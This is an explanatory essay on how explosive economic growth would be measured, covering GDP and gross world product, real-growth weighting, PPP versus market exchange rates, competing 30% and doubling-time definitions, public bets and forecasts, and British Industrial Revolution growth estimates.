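# Measuring explosive economic growth: which variable would show it

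## What do gross world product and real GDP measure?

Explosive economic growth is a hypothetical acceleration of the world economy to about ten times its current growth rate. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), put the figure at 30% growth in gross world product a year, compared with about 3% a year since 1900. Forecasters like to define a technological transformation by its effect on output because governments already publish output figures. Whether the transformation would show up in those figures depends on how statisticians construct them.

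### Final goods, value added and GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, also calls this total "value added" in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)*. Value added is the value of what businesses and government produce, minus the value of what they use up in producing it.

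Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $20, the miller sells flour to a baker for $50, and the baker sells bread to households for $100. GDP is $100 because it counts only the bread, the final good. The wheat and flour are intermediate goods, which other producers use up. Adding up the value added gives the same total: $20 from the farmer, $30 from the miller and $50 from the baker. Adding up every sale gives $170, which is closer to what BEA calls gross output, the sum of sales to final users and sales to other industries. Trade between firms can therefore multiply without raising GDP. If a dealer bought the flour and resold it at cost, total sales would rise by $50 and GDP would stay at $100.

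Whether a good is final or intermediate depends on the buyer's purpose. Flour is a final good when a household buys it. A server that a company will run for several years is also final because it counts as investment, but the electricity that powers it is intermediate.

Statisticians can also calculate GDP by adding up spending, and BEA's *GDP Education* (2020) gives the formula as C + I + G + NX. C is consumer spending, I is private investment, G is government consumption and investment, and NX is exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because the other three terms include goods made abroad. Since all spending becomes somebody's income, GDP also roughly equals the country's total income.

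### Real growth as a weighted average

Nominal GDP measures output at current prices. If every price doubled and output stayed the same, nominal GDP would double. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes so that it tracks quantities. Headlines normally give the real growth rate. For example, the 2.9% growth that BEA reported for the US in 2018 was already adjusted for inflation.

An economy with two goods is enough to show the method.

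| | Year 1 quantity | Year 1 price | Year 2 quantity | Year 2 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 100 | $8 | 102 | $9 |
| Gadgets | 10 | $20 | 15 | $16 |

In year 1 people spend $800 on meals and $200 on gadgets, so nominal GDP is $1,000. In year 2 they spend $918 and $240, so nominal GDP is $1,158, a rise of 15.8%. Valuing the year 2 quantities at year 1 prices (102 meals at $8 and 15 gadgets at $20) gives a real GDP of $1,116, a rise of 11.6%.

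The 11.6% is also the average of the two goods' growth rates, weighted by spending share, and most arguments about explosive growth depend on this calculation. Meals took 80% of spending in year 1 and their quantity grew 2%. Gadgets took 20% and their quantity grew 50%. The weighted average is therefore 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%. A good's growth adds to total growth only in proportion to its share of spending.

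The deflator is the price index that links nominal and real GDP. The reference page *Nominal and Real GDP, GDP Price Index, GDP Deflator* defines it as 100 × nominal GDP ÷ real GDP, which here is 100 × 1,158 ÷ 1,116, or about 103.8. Prices as a whole rose 3.8%, even though gadgets became a fifth cheaper. The deflator also covers the capital goods that businesses buy, which the consumer price index leaves out.

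Year 1 in this example is the base period, which BEA (2019) defines as the period that supplies the weights for a fixed-weighted index. With year 2 as the base period, the same quantities give growth of 9.2%, because gadgets are cheaper in year 2 and so count for less. Many statistical agencies now use chain-weighting, which updates the spending shares every period and links the results, so that no single year's prices set the weights for the whole series.

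### People, inputs and output

A country's GDP can rise because it has more people or because each of them produces more. GDP per person, which is GDP divided by population, isolates the second cause. The growth rates are related by (1 + output growth) = (1 + population growth) × (1 + growth in output per person). At ordinary rates, output growth is approximately the sum of the other two. According to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) *Statistical Appendix* (2026), output in low-income developing countries grew 4.8% in 2025 while output per person grew 2.5%, so population growth accounted for about half of the total. In advanced economies the two rates were 1.9% and 1.6%.

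Davidson favours an account of long-run growth in which better farming and other new ideas mostly allowed the population to grow until about 1880. After that, parents in the richer countries had fewer children as they became wealthier, and new ideas raised incomes instead. If only humans count as people, growth of 30% a year would have to come almost entirely from output per person. With population growing 1% a year, output per person would have to rise 28.7% a year.

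Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they estimate its growth by subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of national income, from the growth of output. Suppose output grows 3%, capital 3% and labour 1%, and capital earns a third of all income. The inputs then account for about 1.7 percentage points of output growth, which leaves about 1.3 points for TFP. That remainder includes better technology, but also better management and measurement error.

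A technological explosion could show up in GDP but not in TFP, as a thought experiment from Davidson illustrates. Giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise world output. Once there were ten billion laptops, another billion would add very little, because a laptop needs a person to use it. Now suppose that AI systems can do any work that a human could do with a laptop. The shortage of workers would no longer limit the value of new machines, and output could grow 30% a year simply because the stock of machines grew 30% a year. In a growth model with that property, TFP could stay flat throughout, since more inputs would explain all of the extra output.

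### Doubling times

Growth compounds, so forecasters often describe a growth rate by the time output takes to double. At an annual growth rate of g, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times the start |
| 19% | 4.0 years | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

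Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate estimates the doubling time well at 3% but badly at the rates that matter here. At 100% growth, it gives 0.7 years instead of one. Compounding also makes "ten times faster" slightly imprecise. Davidson describes 30% growth as ten years of improvement in one, but an economy growing 3% a year grows 34% in ten years and reaches 30% in just under nine. The difference is harmless in conversation, but forecasters converting between growth rates and doubling times should use the exact formula.

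### Adding up the world

Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP. In discussions of growth, GWP is normally adjusted for inflation, just as real GDP is, and the difference between the two is the area they cover. Nominal GWP, which is not adjusted for inflation, moves quite differently. In the IMF's April 2026 tables, world output at current prices and market exchange rates rises about 18%, from $107.2 trillion in 2023 to a projected $126.3 trillion in 2026. The real growth rates for the same three years compound to less than 9%. Inflation and movements in the dollar's exchange rate account for the rest.

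Adding up the output of different countries requires converting their accounts into one currency. One method is to convert everything into dollars at market exchange rates. But a haircut in Delhi may cost a fraction of what the same haircut costs in Chicago, and this method then counts it as less output. The alternative is purchasing power parity (PPP), a conversion rate at which a common basket of goods costs the same in both countries. PPP gives poorer countries more weight because their local services are cheap. World output in 2025 was $210.3 trillion at PPP, compared with $118.2 trillion at market rates.

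The table compares the weights of three large economies. The market-rate shares come from the IMF's October forecasts, as presented in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) for the United States and China, and in Denar.mk's *Ранг-листа на економиите во светот* (2026), a ranking in Macedonian, for India. The PPP shares come directly from the IMF.

| | Share of GWP at market rates, 2026 | Share of GWP at PPP, 2025 | Real growth, 2025 |
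|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 25% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| China | about 17% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| India | about 3% | 8.2% | 7.6% |

World growth is a weighted average of national growth rates, just as growth in the two-good economy was a weighted average of growth in meals and gadgets. India's 7.6% growth adds about 0.6 points to world growth at PPP weights and less than half that at market weights. The world rate therefore depends on the weights even when the national rates are agreed. The IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies* (2026) gives the same forecast with both sets of weights. At PPP weights, the world grew 3.4% in 2025 and would grow 3.1% in 2026. At market weights, which the IMF takes from a three-year moving average of each country's GDP in dollars, the rates are 2.9% and 2.6%.

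The IMF's headline figure for global growth uses purchasing power parity (PPP) weights. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the IMF put this figure at 3.5% for 2025 and still at 3.1% for 2026. The World Bank had expected growth of 2.7% for 2025, closer to the IMF's market-rate figure than to its headline figure, according to *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*, a World Bank text reposted by NL4WorldBank.

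A difference of half a percentage point hardly matters when the threshold is 30%, but the choice of weights matters a great deal if explosive growth starts in one country before the others.

### The leading economy or the world?

Suppose a country with 25% of GWP, roughly the American share at market exchange rates, grows 60% in a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. GWP then grows 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 3% = 17.25%, which is well below a 30% threshold even though the country grew at twice that rate. If the country's share is instead 14.6%, the American share at PPP, GWP grows only 11.3%.

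Growth in gross world product can take years to reflect a boom in one country. If that country grows 60% a year and everyone else grows 3%, world growth reaches 30% only when the country already produces about 47% of world output. A country that starts with 25% of world output passes that share after three years, so world growth exceeds 30% in the fourth. By the end of that year, its economy is about six and a half times its original size. If the country starts with 14.6%, world growth exceeds 30% in the fifth year, and its economy ends that year about ten and a half times its original size.

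This delay is the main reason to watch the leading economy. If a new technology first raises output where firms develop and adopt it, a world average will dilute the effect for years. A world average can also rise for reasons unconnected with the technological frontier. Davidson notes that GWP growth increased between 1900 and 1960 because poorer countries were catching up, while growth of GDP per person in the frontier countries stayed fairly constant. Weaknesses in national accounts also carry over into the world total. When Nigeria moved its accounts to a new base year, with better coverage of digital and informal activity, its nominal GDP for 2019 rose by 40.8%. Nigeria is only about 1% of the world economy, so the total barely moved, but the revision suggests that some national figures are very rough.

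However, a country can easily pass a national growth threshold for reasons unrelated to technological transformation, as Guyana and Macao did. Guyana, a small fuel exporter, grew 63.3% in 2022, when the world grew 3.8%. Its growth exceeded 30% in four of the six years from 2020 to 2025, and its output multiplied about six and a half times. Macao grew 75.3% in 2023, but its earlier losses were so deep that its output was still about a fifth below the 2019 level. A sensible rule would exclude small economies and rebounds, but someone would then have to decide which country is the leading one. The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates and China has the largest at PPP, but neither has the highest income per person.

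Trade is one reason to track gross world product as well as national GDP. Because GDP excludes imports, an investment boom that uses imported equipment raises output abroad as well as at home. Business Standard reports that the IMF expects the large import content of American AI investment to offset its boost to US growth. Some of the production counts toward Taiwan's GDP instead. The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow 10.7% in 2026 on demand for chips, according to Zee News' *IMF की बड़ी चेतावनी* (2026, in Hindi). Gross world product counts this output once, wherever it is produced, because one country's imports are another's exports and the two cancel.

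The leading economy's real GDP seems better than GWP for detecting explosive growth early, provided that the economy is large, its output is above its previous peak and the growth lasts more than a year. GWP is the better measure of how far a change has spread. A forecast of 30% growth should specify the territory it covers. If it covers the world, it should also specify whether countries' output is weighted at PPP or market exchange rates, because a boom confined to the United States could reach the threshold a year later at PPP.

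## How fast must growth be to count as explosive?

A forecast of explosive growth must specify a growth threshold and the territory it applies to. Published definitions differ on whether the growth must happen or only be possible, how long it must last, and which earlier level of output to compare it with. These differences can change the date of an explosion by several years, and sometimes affect whether growth counts as explosive at all.

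### The main definitions

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested using world output to tell a slow AI takeoff from a fast one. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability or impact. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had sorted takeoffs by duration, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries and fast ones lasting minutes to days. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Christiano would call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He predicted that this would happen, and that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year doubling.

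Christiano's test depends on the order of two doublings of output, one over four years (average growth of about 19% a year) and one over a single year (100%). In a slow takeoff, the four-year doubling comes first, so people get some warning from several years of extraordinary growth before growth becomes faster still.

The word "complete" matters because the test only separates slow takeoffs from fast ones if the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. If output doubles in one year, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending at the same moment, unless it shrank during the first three. Counting overlapping intervals would therefore classify nearly every takeoff as slow.

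Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, needed a definition to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Her 2020 report defined it more precisely as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she described it more briefly as AI "capable of causing" that acceleration.

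The assumption about use separates what the software can do from how quickly people adopt it. If governments banned a system that could have run most of the economy, growth might stay at 3%, but the system would still count as transformative. The drawback is that published statistics alone can't show whether a system is transformative, because someone would have to estimate how fast the economy would have grown with full adoption.

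Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, paraphrased Cotra's definition as AI that drives GWP to grow about 20–30% a year, omitting the assumption about adoption. His own 30% threshold also refers to actual growth, so anyone can check it against published figures. Taken literally, however, it would count a recovery from a disaster. If GWP fell from 100 to 70 and then recovered to 98 in a year, it would grow 40% that year but remain below its level before the disaster.

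*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts growth as explosive only if real GWP in one year exceeds 130% of its highest value in any previous year. This excludes recoveries from a slump, since after a fall from 100 to 70, GWP would have to pass 130 rather than 91. The definition also requires the figures to come from statistical agencies working under conditions at least as good as those in today's frontier economies, which includes covering new products and collecting data often enough. Without this requirement, an explosion could fail the test because the agencies had stopped measuring output properly. The requirement doesn't help if the standard methods themselves understate growth.

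### One growth path, several dates

Suppose world output has long grown 3% a year and then accelerates, so that each year's growth is roughly 1.6 times the previous year's. The table starts with output at 100.

| Year | Growth | Output at end of year | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | |
| 3 | 8% | 117 | |
| 4 | 13% | 132 | |
| 5 | 21% | 160 | |
| 6 | 34% | 214 | Growth passes 30%, and output passes 130% of its previous maximum |
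| 7 | 55% | 332 | Output completes a four-year doubling |
| 8 | 89% | 627 | |
| 9 | 144% | 1,530 | Output doubles in one year |

Under both Davidson's definition and Erdil and Besiroglu's, growth becomes explosive in year 6. At the end of that year, output is 1.98 times its level at the end of year 2, so it does not complete a four-year doubling until the end of year 7. The first one-year doubling comes later, in year 9, so this counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, even though growth rises from 8% to 144% in six years.

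The table alone does not give a date under Cotra's definition, because the date depends on how quickly people adopted the software. If they adopted it as soon as it became profitable, tenfold growth would also arrive in year 6. But software with that potential could have existed in year 2, and businesses could have taken four years to reorganise around it. Davidson's paraphrase makes the date uncertain by another year, because growth passes 20% in year 5.

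Christiano's version with longer intervals gives the opposite result for the same path. The first eight-year doubling finishes at the end of year 6, when the first two-year doubling, which covers years 6 and 7, is already half over. Anyone who cites "Christiano's definition" should therefore specify which pair of doublings they mean.

An economy could instead grow 3% a year for three years and 120% in the fourth. It would then pass the 30% threshold and double in the same year, with no complete four-year doubling beforehand. Under Christiano's test, this is a fast takeoff. Under the 30% tests, both paths count as explosive and only the dates differ, so those tests cannot show whether anyone had a warning.

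An economy could follow the second path even if AI improved gradually. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts out tiny, it can grow quickly for years while barely affecting the total. A reply to the post gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for humans, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles in a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. During the previous four years, AI output went from almost nothing to 100% of human output. That nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so the takeoff just counts as slow.

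This result depends on the assumption that AI output triples each year. If it grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI output was only an eighth of human output, long before the economy had completed a four-year doubling. So under these assumptions, the outcome of Christiano's test depends on whether AI output grows by more than a factor of about three each year.

### Why anyone expects such rates

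The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that people can turn extra output into more machines and research, but not quickly into more workers. Before birth rates fell, extra output also led to more people, whose ideas raised output again. According to Davidson, AI systems that could replace human labour would restore this loop, because extra output could pay for more AI systems. Economists call an input accumulable if investment can increase its stock. With full automation, every important input might be accumulable.

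Erdil and Besiroglu express the argument in a model with two equations. Output is

Y = A × K^β

where A is the level of technology and K is capital, including the machines that do the work of people. The parameter β determines how much extra capital raises output. Technology improves according to

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is investment in research. A larger λ means that extra research effort speeds up progress more, and a larger φ means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly as technology advances. The model predicts accelerating growth if

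λ/φ + β > 1.

If capital and research investment both rise by 1%, the extra capital raises output by about β%, and the extra research eventually raises technology, and therefore output, by about λ/φ%. If these two gains add up to more than 1%, output rises by a larger percentage than the inputs did. Reinvesting the same share of output then produces a larger percentage gain in the next round.

For λ/φ, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32, from research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the American economy. The condition then holds if β is above 0.68. If machines can do every job, doubling the number of machines should double output, which would make β equal to 1. In today's economy, β is closer to capital's share of income. With a share of 0.3, the sum of λ/φ and β is only 0.62, which fits with growth in rich countries not having accelerated. On this account, full automation would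 raise the sum to 1.32, well above the 1 needed to meet the condition.

This argument holds up fairly well even if ideas become harder to find, because the estimate of 0.32 already reflects that. Inputs that nobody can accumulate are a bigger problem. If land, energy or tasks that only humans can do accounted for more than about a third of production, β could fall below 0.68 and growth would not accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu also take regulation seriously as an obstacle. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against high confidence in that estimate. The condition also concerns only whether growth accelerates, so an economy could satisfy it and still take decades to reach 30% growth.

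Their second argument needs no technological progress at all. In this model, output depends on workers and capital, and investment can create AI workers. If α is labour's share of income (0.7 in their calculation) and s is the share of output that people save and invest, the economy settles at a growth rate above 30% when

cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

An estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, combined with the price of computer hardware at the time, gives a cost of about $15,000 per AI worker. A saving rate of 20% is then just enough for 30% growth. Growth is proportional to the saving rate divided by the cost to the power of 0.7, so the result is sensitive to the brain estimate. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, growth would be about 6%.

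The third argument is that rapid automation might cause a temporary boom, raising output to a much higher level without permanently changing its growth rate. If automation multiplied output by ten over eight years, growth would average 33% a year and then return to normal. All the definitions based on a single year's growth would count this as explosive.

### Growth without bound and infinite output

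Economists also use "explosive growth" in senses without a 30% threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of growth models by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, which covers cases where the growth rate increases without bound and cases where output approaches infinity in finite time.

In the first case, growth could start at 3% and rise by one percentage point every year. It would reach 30% after 27 years and 100% after 97 years, and would eventually exceed any given rate, but output would still be finite on every date.

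Output can only become infinite by a particular date if the growth rate rises faster than this. The usual example is hyperbolic growth, which follows the equation

dY/dt = k × Y^c, with c greater than 1.

The larger the economy becomes, the faster it grows. If g is the initial growth rate, output becomes infinite after 1 ÷ ((c − 1) × g) years. With initial growth of 3% and c equal to 1.5, that takes about 67 years. The growth rate takes the first 60 of those years to rise from 3% to 30%, then rises without limit over the remaining seven. Erdil and Besiroglu's first model has this form when its condition holds.

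Nobody thinks output will literally become infinite, so a model that predicts it must stop applying at some point, presumably when growth runs into physical limits. This makes the dates from such models hard to interpret. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of GWP since 10,000 BCE, and Davidson reports that it reaches infinity by 2047. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he reports that the model gave a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% by 2043. Such a forecast mostly extrapolates from past accelerations, and the curve contains no information about AI.

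The economists' definitions and the 30% threshold can also give different results. In Erdil and Besiroglu's second model, the economy could grow at a constant 40% a year for as long as the model's assumptions held, which is explosive by the 30% test but not by either of the economists' definitions. A growth rate that rose by one percentage point every decade would be unbounded, but it would take 270 years to get from 3% to 30%.

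### How bets have worded the question

People who bet on explosive growth have to define it in advance. In 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet with Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to raise growth dramatically. Barnett wins if, by January 1, 2043, real GWP exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the stakes as $2,000 against $500, invested in the S&P 500, so the bet is fair if Barnett has a 20% chance of winning. Explaining why he expected to win, Caplan questioned how GWP could "more than double in a year", although Barnett needs growth of only 30%.

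In an earlier bet with Ted Sanders, Barnett also wins if world primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous peak. Physical expansion would therefore count even if it did not appear in GWP.

Caplan's later bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, concerns the level of output rather than growth in one year. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms: Karnofsky wins if real GWP in any year up to 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Steady growth of 7.2% a year, far below 30%, would quadruple output in 20 years. One year of 30% growth and 19 years of 3% growth would multiply it by only about 2.3. They also agreed to judge GWP "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so if AI systems produced large quantities of goods in outer space and the official figures left them out, Caplan would include them.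 This covers more possible outcomes than an official series does, but both sides have to trust Caplan's judgement.

The most carefully specified terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, which the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others agreed in August 2026. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from a year or more earlier. Using the past peak rules out rebounds from recessions. Only humans count as people, because counting AI systems too could hide an enormous rise in output per human. The bet uses a named Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) series and pays out as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, even if BEA later revises the figure. If the result is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for BEA's third estimate. The odds are 4:1.

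If the growth path in the table described American output per person, MacAskill's side would win the bet in year 5, a year before the path met the 30% tests. The odds show only that one side thought the probability was above 20% and the other thought it was below, so they are not a forecast.

### How forecasters have answered

Two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, cover the event in the Caplan–Barnett bet. Users answering *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave Caplan a chance of about 85%, leaving about 15% for Barnett. Users answering *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) had to choose a date for the event. Their median in November 2025 was January 2055, but their lower quartile was December 2035, which implies a chance of more than 25% by 2043.

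On Manifold, which uses play money, the probability was 45% in July 2025. The rules for Barnett's question there, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, accept inflation-adjusted figures from the World Bank, the IMF, the UN or another credible institution, but don't specify whether to add up countries at PPP or at market exchange rates. The event is nearly identical in all three cases, so most of the difference between 15% and 45% must come from who answered, when, and whether they had to give a date or a probability.

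The question format seems to matter within Metaculus too. In November 2025, the estimate for Barnett's (2020) question, *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?*, was 3.79%. On a question about the fastest growth in any year of this century, the median was 11.2% and the upper quartile was 30.1%. That implies about a 25% chance of a 30% year before 2100, whereas the median date of 2055 implies about a 50% chance by 2055. Asking for a date may encourage people to imagine that the event will happen, while asking for a growth rate may encourage them to start from past rates. Different groups also answered the two questions, with 51 people forecasting the maximum and 114 forecasting the date.

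Some very different thresholds produced similar forecasts. In June 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) was December 2052, only about two years before the median date for a year of 30% growth. Forecasters may expect growth either to stay ordinary or to become extremely fast, with little time in between. One year of 30% growth and nine years of 3% growth would average 5.4%, and a second 30% year in the decade would raise the average well past 6%.

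The questions based on doublings are harder to reconcile. Users gave a 57% chance in Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which copies Christiano's test, and 61% in Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). But *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely, 2020) asked about a four-year doubling before 2050, and the forecast was only 43%. Metaculus has scheduled both four-year questions to resolve in 2050, and a four-year doubling that comes first cannot be more likely than any four-year doubling by the same date. Many forecasters probably ignored the 2018 question's deadline and considered only the order of events if such fast growth ever happens.

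Conditional questions leave out the uncertainty about when AI will arrive. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), Metaculus users gave a 58% chance of growth of at least 30% in one of the following 15 years. In another Metaculus question, *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match humans across most tasks), users estimated when world GDP would first be 25% higher than in every previous year. The median in March 2025 was about four years after AGI, with a middle range from two years before to 15 years after.

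Economists have given much lower forecasts, although their survey used a different measure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports their forecasts of average annual growth in US real GDP over two five-year periods. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with academic co-authors between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave one forecast without any assumption about AI and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows each group's median forecasts, and the last column gives the median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for the rapid scenario.

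| Group | 2025–2029, no assumption | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, no assumption | 2045–2049, rapid AI | Range for 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives economists' median forecasts of annual growth in the later period as 2% in the slow-progress scenario and 2.8% in the moderate one. Even the rapid scenario's median is only 1.5 percentage points above the slow scenario's. Economists put the chance of the rapid scenario at 14%.

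A five-year average only partly hides a single year of 30% growth. If output grew 30% in one year and 2.5% in each of the other four, the average would be 7.5%. That is above the economists' typical 90th-percentile forecast, even assuming rapid AI progress, so most of them evidently thought a 30% year in 2045–2049 was unlikely. A bigger problem is that the forecasts leave out 2030 to 2044, so an explosion that began in 2033 and ended in 2040 would not appear in either period.

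The economists' reasons suggest that few of them had such a boom in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists reasons including slow adoption, ageing populations and shortages of chips and energy. Some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts said that US GDP might no longer be a relevant indicator, for example because it was unclear whether it would include production in space. The published distributions also give little information about extreme outcomes, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they combined the respondents' forecasts, and the AI experts' 90th percentile reached the cap. An expert who expected 12% growth and one who expected 40% therefore look the same in the combined results.

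Longer averages can hide far more. Davidson discusses an earlier survey in which every expert was at least 90% confident that growth in GDP per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. If output per person normally grows 2% a year, an 80-year average below 5% could still include nine years of 30% growth. Davidson doubts that the experts meant to allow for this, because the distributions fitted to their answers gave explosive growth a probability far below 1%. But the organisers had shown them growth data only from 1900 to 2000, and had not asked about outcomes with less than a 10% chance.

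## Would these definitions have caught the Industrial Revolution?

Forecasters who define transformative AI by its effect on growth usually take the Industrial Revolution as their model. But Britain's economy grew only about 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830, while cotton mills and steam engines were spreading. That is too slow to meet any of the definitions based on 30% growth or four-year doublings. A test that compares growth with past growth does better, but the result depends on how far back the comparison goes and whose figures it uses.

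### How fast Britain grew

Britain had no national accounts in 1800, so historians have reconstructed them. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published influential estimates in 1962. Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley revised them sharply downwards in the 1980s and early 1990s, and in 2015 Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors published annual estimates built up from the output of farms, industries and services. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) compares growth rates based on the oldest and newest of these estimates.

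| Annual growth | Based on Deane and Cole | Based on Broadberry and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Output, about 1760–1800 | 1.1% | 0.85% up to 1780, then 1.48% |
| Output, about 1800–1830 | 2.7% | 1.62% |
| Output, about 1830–1860 | 2.5% | 2.36% (up to 1856) |
| Labour productivity, about 1800–1830 | 1.3% | 0.29% |
| Total factor productivity, about 1800–1830 | 1.3% | 0.19% |

The growth estimates for 1800 to 1830 changed most. Output multiplied by 2.2 over those thirty years on the old figures, but by only 1.6 on the new ones. Crafts and Harley's 1992 estimate of about 1.9% a year implies a multiple of about 1.8. The old figures fitted the economist W. W. Rostow's idea of a "take-off", in which investment surges and growth jumps within a few decades, led by industries such as cotton and iron. On the new figures, growth rose gradually for about a century, and before 1830 nearly all of it came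 from additional workers and capital.

Part of the error came from the deflator. Deane and Cole had estimated nominal national income in selected years and converted it into real terms with an unsuitable price index, which overstated output growth. The same method gave an implausibly high growth rate for commerce, according to *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry and van Leeuwen, 2010).

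A separate mistake exaggerated the growth of industry. The economist Walther Hoffmann had built an index of industrial production from series that covered only 56% of industrial output. To make the weights add up to 100%, he scaled all of them up in proportion. This nearly doubled the weights of cotton and iron, which grew much faster than the rest. Crafts and Harley left those two weights unchanged and scaled up only the others.

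To illustrate the size of the error with invented numbers, suppose cotton and iron made up 15% of industrial output and grew 6% a year, while everything else grew 1%. Industry as a whole then grew 0.15 × 6% + 0.85 × 1% = 1.75%. Hoffmann's method would raise the weight of cotton and iron to 27% and give growth of 2.3%.

The fast-growing industries were also a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4% of British workers, fewer than domestic service and distribution (Crafts 2014, *Industrialization*). If their share of output matched their share of employment, and the rest of the economy grew 1.5%, they would have had to more than triple their output in a single year to bring total growth to 30%.

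Revisions have also raised some growth estimates. Historians now think industry already employed about a third of British workers in 1759, more than they believed in the 1980s. Industrial employment therefore grew less during the Industrial Revolution than Crafts and Harley first thought, and output per industrial worker must have grown faster. Crafts nevertheless finds that their account of the economy as a whole still holds.

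### When a statistician would have noticed

In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) extended the annual estimates to 1913 and looked for changes in trend. Growth in total GDP rose after 1781, but growth in GDP per person did not rise until after 1822, because the growing population absorbed most of the extra output in between. Modern growth therefore started four decades later when measured by GDP per person than by total GDP. The table gives the trend growth rates of both variables before and after each of these breaks and an earlier one.

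| Series and date of the break | Growth before | Growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total GDP, 1781 | 0.60% | 2.04% | 3.4 |
| GDP per person, 1822 | 0.27% | 1.03% | 3.8 |
| GDP per person, 1663 | 0.03% | 0.84% | 28 |

Crafts and Mills chose the dates with hindsight. They picked them by eye, guided by Broadberry and his co-authors' narrative, then checked that nearby dates fitted the data less well. Another study allowed only two breaks in GDP per person between 1270 and 2011 and placed them at 1582 and 1853.

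Someone living at the time would have had to wait to recognise the change, because output moved up and down by several per cent from year to year and bad years tended to come in runs. A rough calculation, using swings of the size in Crafts and Mills's equations, suggests that distinguishing a 2.04% trend in total output from a 0.60% trend with 95% confidence would have taken about 20 years of new data. For GDP per person, it would have taken about 30 years. An observer would then have recognised the change in total output around 1800 and the change in output per person in the 1850s. Modern surveys would contain less error than reconstructed data and might have shortened the wait, but harvests and wars would still have moved output.

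A test requiring a tenfold rise in the growth rate would have missed both of the later breaks, since growth rose less than fourfold each time. Total growth kept rising after 1781, but on Crafts and Mills's preferred curve it peaked at 2.27% in 1857, still less than four times the old rate. At 2.27%, output takes about 31 years to double.

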